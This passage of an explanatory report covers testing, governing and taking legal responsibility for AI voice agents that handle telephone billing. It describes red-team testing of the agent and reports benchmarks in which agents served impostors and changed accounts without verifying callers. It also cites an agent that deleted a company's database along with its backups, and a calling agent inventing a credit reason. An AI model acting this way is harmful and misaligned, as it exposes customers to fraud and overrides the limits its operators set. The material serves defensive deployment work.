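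The telephone company can give skilled testers, or AI agents acting as testers, a goal such as changing Maria's address. It should give them the answering agent's full instructions, the result of every attempt and a fixed budget, and measure how many attempts they make before the first success. After each fix the testers should start again, since a real attacker would look for a way around the fix. The company should use fixed scripts for repeating attacks that once worked, and should keep these scripts permanently and rerun them after every change.

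Testing the gate takes much less guesswork because it is ordinary software with fixed rules, and the company can test every rule directly. The example policy has five kinds of action and three states, so there are 15 combinations to test, plus cases just below, at and just above each dollar limit. The company should also send two credit requests at the same instant to check that the running total stays correct. It can then use phone calls mainly to test whether the model can get around the gate.

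### What the newest benchmarks found

| Benchmark | Test | Tasks completed | Identification and authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, bank cards | 300 calls to each of 11 systems | 43–71% | Passed 35 of 99 calls that tested whether they kept details private |
| Meyer and colleagues, utility bills | 300 calls to each of 14 systems | 17–45% | Kept to the access rule on 99% of calls |
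| Baali and Raj, billing support | 306 calls to each of 13 versions of one agent | 6–45% | Served impostors 40 times in 117 calls |
| Ray and colleagues, retail, airline and telecom | 278 tasks for each of 3 systems | 26–38% with realistic audio | Misheard names and emails blocked many tasks |
| *μ-Bench*, several people sharing an agent | 408 cases with tools for each of 4 systems | 50–65% | Unauthorised or misattributed tool calls in 22–72% of sessions |

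These percentages aren't comparable because each benchmark defines success differently. Baali and Raj, for example, count a call as failed if a single reply is slow. The callers were also all synthetic.

In the utility benchmark, agents completed 56% of calls with two requests, 35% with three and 24% with four. Grok Voice led at 44.7%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Live at 40.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Live at 39.2%, but the margins of error overlap.

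Baali and Raj's impostor result is the most useful for the telephone company. Their agents could use a tool that compared the caller's voice with the account holder's, with a threshold set to accept the right voice and reject every impostor in the test. The agents could therefore get a correct answer on every call, but they still served impostors about a third of the time. Over all the calls, agents changed an account more than 400 times before they had looked it up and checked the voice, which the tools evidently allowed.

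In the utility benchmark, by contrast, agents kept to the rule in large part because a gate enforced the check. Two of Baali and Raj's 13 versions, both running on Claude models, never served an impostor. But each faced only nine impostor calls, and nine calls without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of 28%.

### The same tasks in speech and in text

Ray and colleagues took their 278 tasks from a text benchmark and kept the same tools, policies and scoring. GPT-5, which can reason at length before it answers, completed 85% of the tasks in text. The three voice systems completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with realistic audio, which had noise, varied accents and interruptions. The gap between text and voice was widest on the telecom tasks, which include billing enquiries. GPT-5 completed 90% of these tasks in text, and the voice systems completed 18%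 to 40% with realistic audio.

Only part of this gap comes from mishearing. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before it answers, completed 54% of the tasks, about the same as the best voice system on clean audio. By April 2026, a reasoning voice model from xAI had reached 67%, according to Ray and colleagues, who run the leaderboard at the company Sierra. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted written tool-calling tests into speech and kept the original correct answers. On one set of tasks, models scored only 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with speech than with text, mostly because they misheard the values they had to enter.

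Mishearing does the most damage when an agent is identifying the customer. Two reviewers went through 91 failed calls from Ray and colleagues' tests and found that this step was the main obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, and could then do nothing else on the call.

The telephone company can make the same comparison with its own agent by running each test scenario in text as well as by phone. If the agent fails in both, the fault is probably in its instructions or tools. If it fails only by phone, the company should check the speech recogniser and the timing, or move that step to the keypad.

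### Agent Reliability Profiles

A company may also want to show its test results to a regulator or business partner. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for this. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, and several co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks.

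A profile makes one claim about one installed agent, that it works reliably within stated limits. There are four kinds of limit:

- **Autonomy**, from T0, where a person does the work, to T4, where the agent acts without asking.
- **Setting**, such as home customers' billing calls.
- **Actions** that the agent may and may not take, in twelve classes.
- **Controls**, such as gates, logs and a tested off switch.

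A Level 1 profile is based on the company's documents, Level 2 on the company's own tests, and Level 3 on tests by an independent assessor. The four kinds of limit can have different levels, and the profile's overall level is the lowest of them. Failing a critical test blocks the profile, however good the average score is. A new model or tool can void a profile, and the sample profiles expire after a month.

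These rules would improve on the safety claims of most vendors, who seldom state which version they tested or when the claim lapses. The treatment of human approval is also realistic, because the profile must rate an agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest if the logs show that staff approve everything by reflex. Under that rule, many agents with a "human in the loop" would move up a tier.

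The classes of action fit the telephone company poorly. They depend mainly on how hard an action is to undo, and updates to customer records count as reversible internal changes. Changing a customer's contact address falls in that class, yet it is the most dangerous thing the answering agent can do. Profiles have separate notes on customer impact, which could flag the danger, but a reader who looked only at the class would miss it.

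The larger problem is that the proposal has no results yet. Hsu and colleagues leave open how many times to repeat a test, how consistently two reviewers would classify the same agent, and which measures predict real incidents. A profile also doesn't cover cybersecurity or consumer law. The telephone company could benefit from using the format in its own records and in its contract with the answering agent's supplier, but it shouldn't accept a Level 1 profile as evidence that anything works.

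### What each call record needs

Suppose an employee approves the $60 credit, and months later somebody asks why. The company needs to be able to reconstruct the decision without relying on anyone's memory:

| Part | What the company stores |
|---|---|
| Caller evidence | The number shown and its signature grade, whether the caller announced an AI, and when the code matched |
| Delegation | What Maria allowed, when she allowed it, how she had signed in, and any cancellation |
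| Credential | The token's serial number, limits and expiry time, but never the token |
| Gate decision | The request, the facts the gate used, the version of the rule and the outcome |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and exactly what the screen showed |
| Result | The billing system's own reference for the credit |

Every entry for a call needs the same call number, and the record should name the versions of the model and its instructions. Suppose Maria complains in March that she never agreed to close the dispute for $40. The delegation entry shows that her agent was not allowed to accept a settlement, and the approval entry shows that she did not accept one in the app, so the company still owes her a decision on the other $20.

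None of this requires recording the call. A recording helps in disputes about what somebody said, such as whether the answering agent promised a credit, but it also captures far more personal information than the company needs and creates legal duties.

US federal law lets one party to a call record it, but California and several other states require every party's consent to record a confidential call. California lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. Companies usually announce the recording at the start of the call, but here the announcement reaches Maria's agent and not Maria. It is unclear whether software can consent for her. The company can avoid the question by putting the notice on the app screen where she creates the code.

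The voice software's supplier may create a separate legal problem. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let callers to Verizon and other companies proceed with a claim that Google's call-centre AI had eavesdropped on them. The judge held that, at that stage, it was enough to allege that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. A telephone company should therefore bar its supplier, in the contract and in the software's settings, from using calls for anything except providing the service.

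Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A company could reasonably delete recordings after a few months unless a dispute is open, and keep the much smaller decision records for as long as a customer could still bring a claim.

### Withdrawing access during an incident

Suppose that a software update at 9 a.m. makes the gate accept any active code for any account. At 11 a.m. a customer calls to ask about a dispute that somebody else opened. The company should act in this order:

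1. **Close the gate to changes.** One setting makes it refuse every credit and address change from the next tool call onwards. Logging disputes can continue.
2. **Revoke the tokens.** The login server cancels every session and every token it issued from one. Closing the gate doesn't stop somebody who has copied a token and can reach the billing system directly. The cancellation takes effect at once only if the billing system checks for it.
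3. **Cancel the customers' codes.** They are records in the company's own database, so it can end them all at once, whichever calling service the customers use. Honest customers will need new ones.
4. **Move callers to staff.** The agent tells callers that it can't make changes and offers a transfer or a call back.
5. **Save the records, then find the damage.** Staff search for every call since 9 a.m. in which the code belonged to a different account from the one that the agent opened.
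6. **Reverse the changes and notify customers.**
7. **Restart slowly.** The company adds the failure to its permanent tests, reruns them all, and sends the agent a small share of calls before the rest.

Few companies could cope with the calls if they switched the agent off completely, though that would be simpler. At the call volume assumed for the approval rota, 1,500 calls arrive in the busiest hour, and at five minutes each, answering them would take at least 125 employees. An agent that can only take messages keeps the queue manageable while staff handle the urgent calls.

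Credits are easy to reverse on the next bill, although the company may prefer to let honest customers keep $25 they received through its mistake. Address changes are harder to reverse because staff have to restore the old address, hold any mail, and cancel password resets and logins that happened after the change. The old address must be stored where the agent's credentials can't alter it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, also deleted the backups. FCC rules already require phone companies to notify a customer immediately when the address on an account changes, and forbid sending that notice to the new address.

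The company should rehearse withdrawing the agent's access on an ordinary day and time how long the agent can still make changes after the decision. It should also check whether blocking those changes requires an engineer who may be asleep.

### Who is responsible

The best-known decision about a company's own agent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision binds no other court, but its reasoning is hard to fault. If the answering agent tells Maria that it has credited $60, the telephone company should expect to honour the credit.

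US law treats a customer's agent in much the same way. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, regards a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Maria could therefore be bound by a settlement that her agent accepted. Her grant protects her because the company's records show that the agent had no authority to settle, and a company can't reasonably rely on authority it knows the agent lacks.

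The telephone company never agreed to Grok Bot's terms, so the clause that makes the customer responsible for calls doesn't prevent the company from pursuing the provider over a faulty or badly supervised agent. Courts have shown some willingness to let people sue software suppliers directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could proceed against Workday, which made the screening software, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers using it. That was an early ruling in a discrimination case, so it is only weak evidence of how courts would treat phone calls.

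From these general rules, the likely division looks like this:

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss first | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The answering agent promises a credit that it never issues | The company | Recording or transcript |
| The calling agent accepts $40 against Maria's instructions | The company, if its records showed the limit, and otherwise Maria | Delegation entry |
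| The calling agent invents a reason for a credit | Maria, who may have a claim against its provider | Recording and bill |
| A thief uses a stolen code to obtain account details | The company, unless Maria was careless with the code | Caller evidence and the app's notices |
| The gate accepts the wrong code | The company, which may recover the cost from its supplier | Gate decision |

The company's contract with its supplier determines how much of a loss the company can pass on. The contract should require notice before the supplier changes the model, access to complete logs, and help within a fixed time during an incident. Suppliers commonly cap their liability at a set number of months' fees, and the losses from a single morning could be far greater. The company should therefore compare the cap with the most its agent could give away before anyone noticed.
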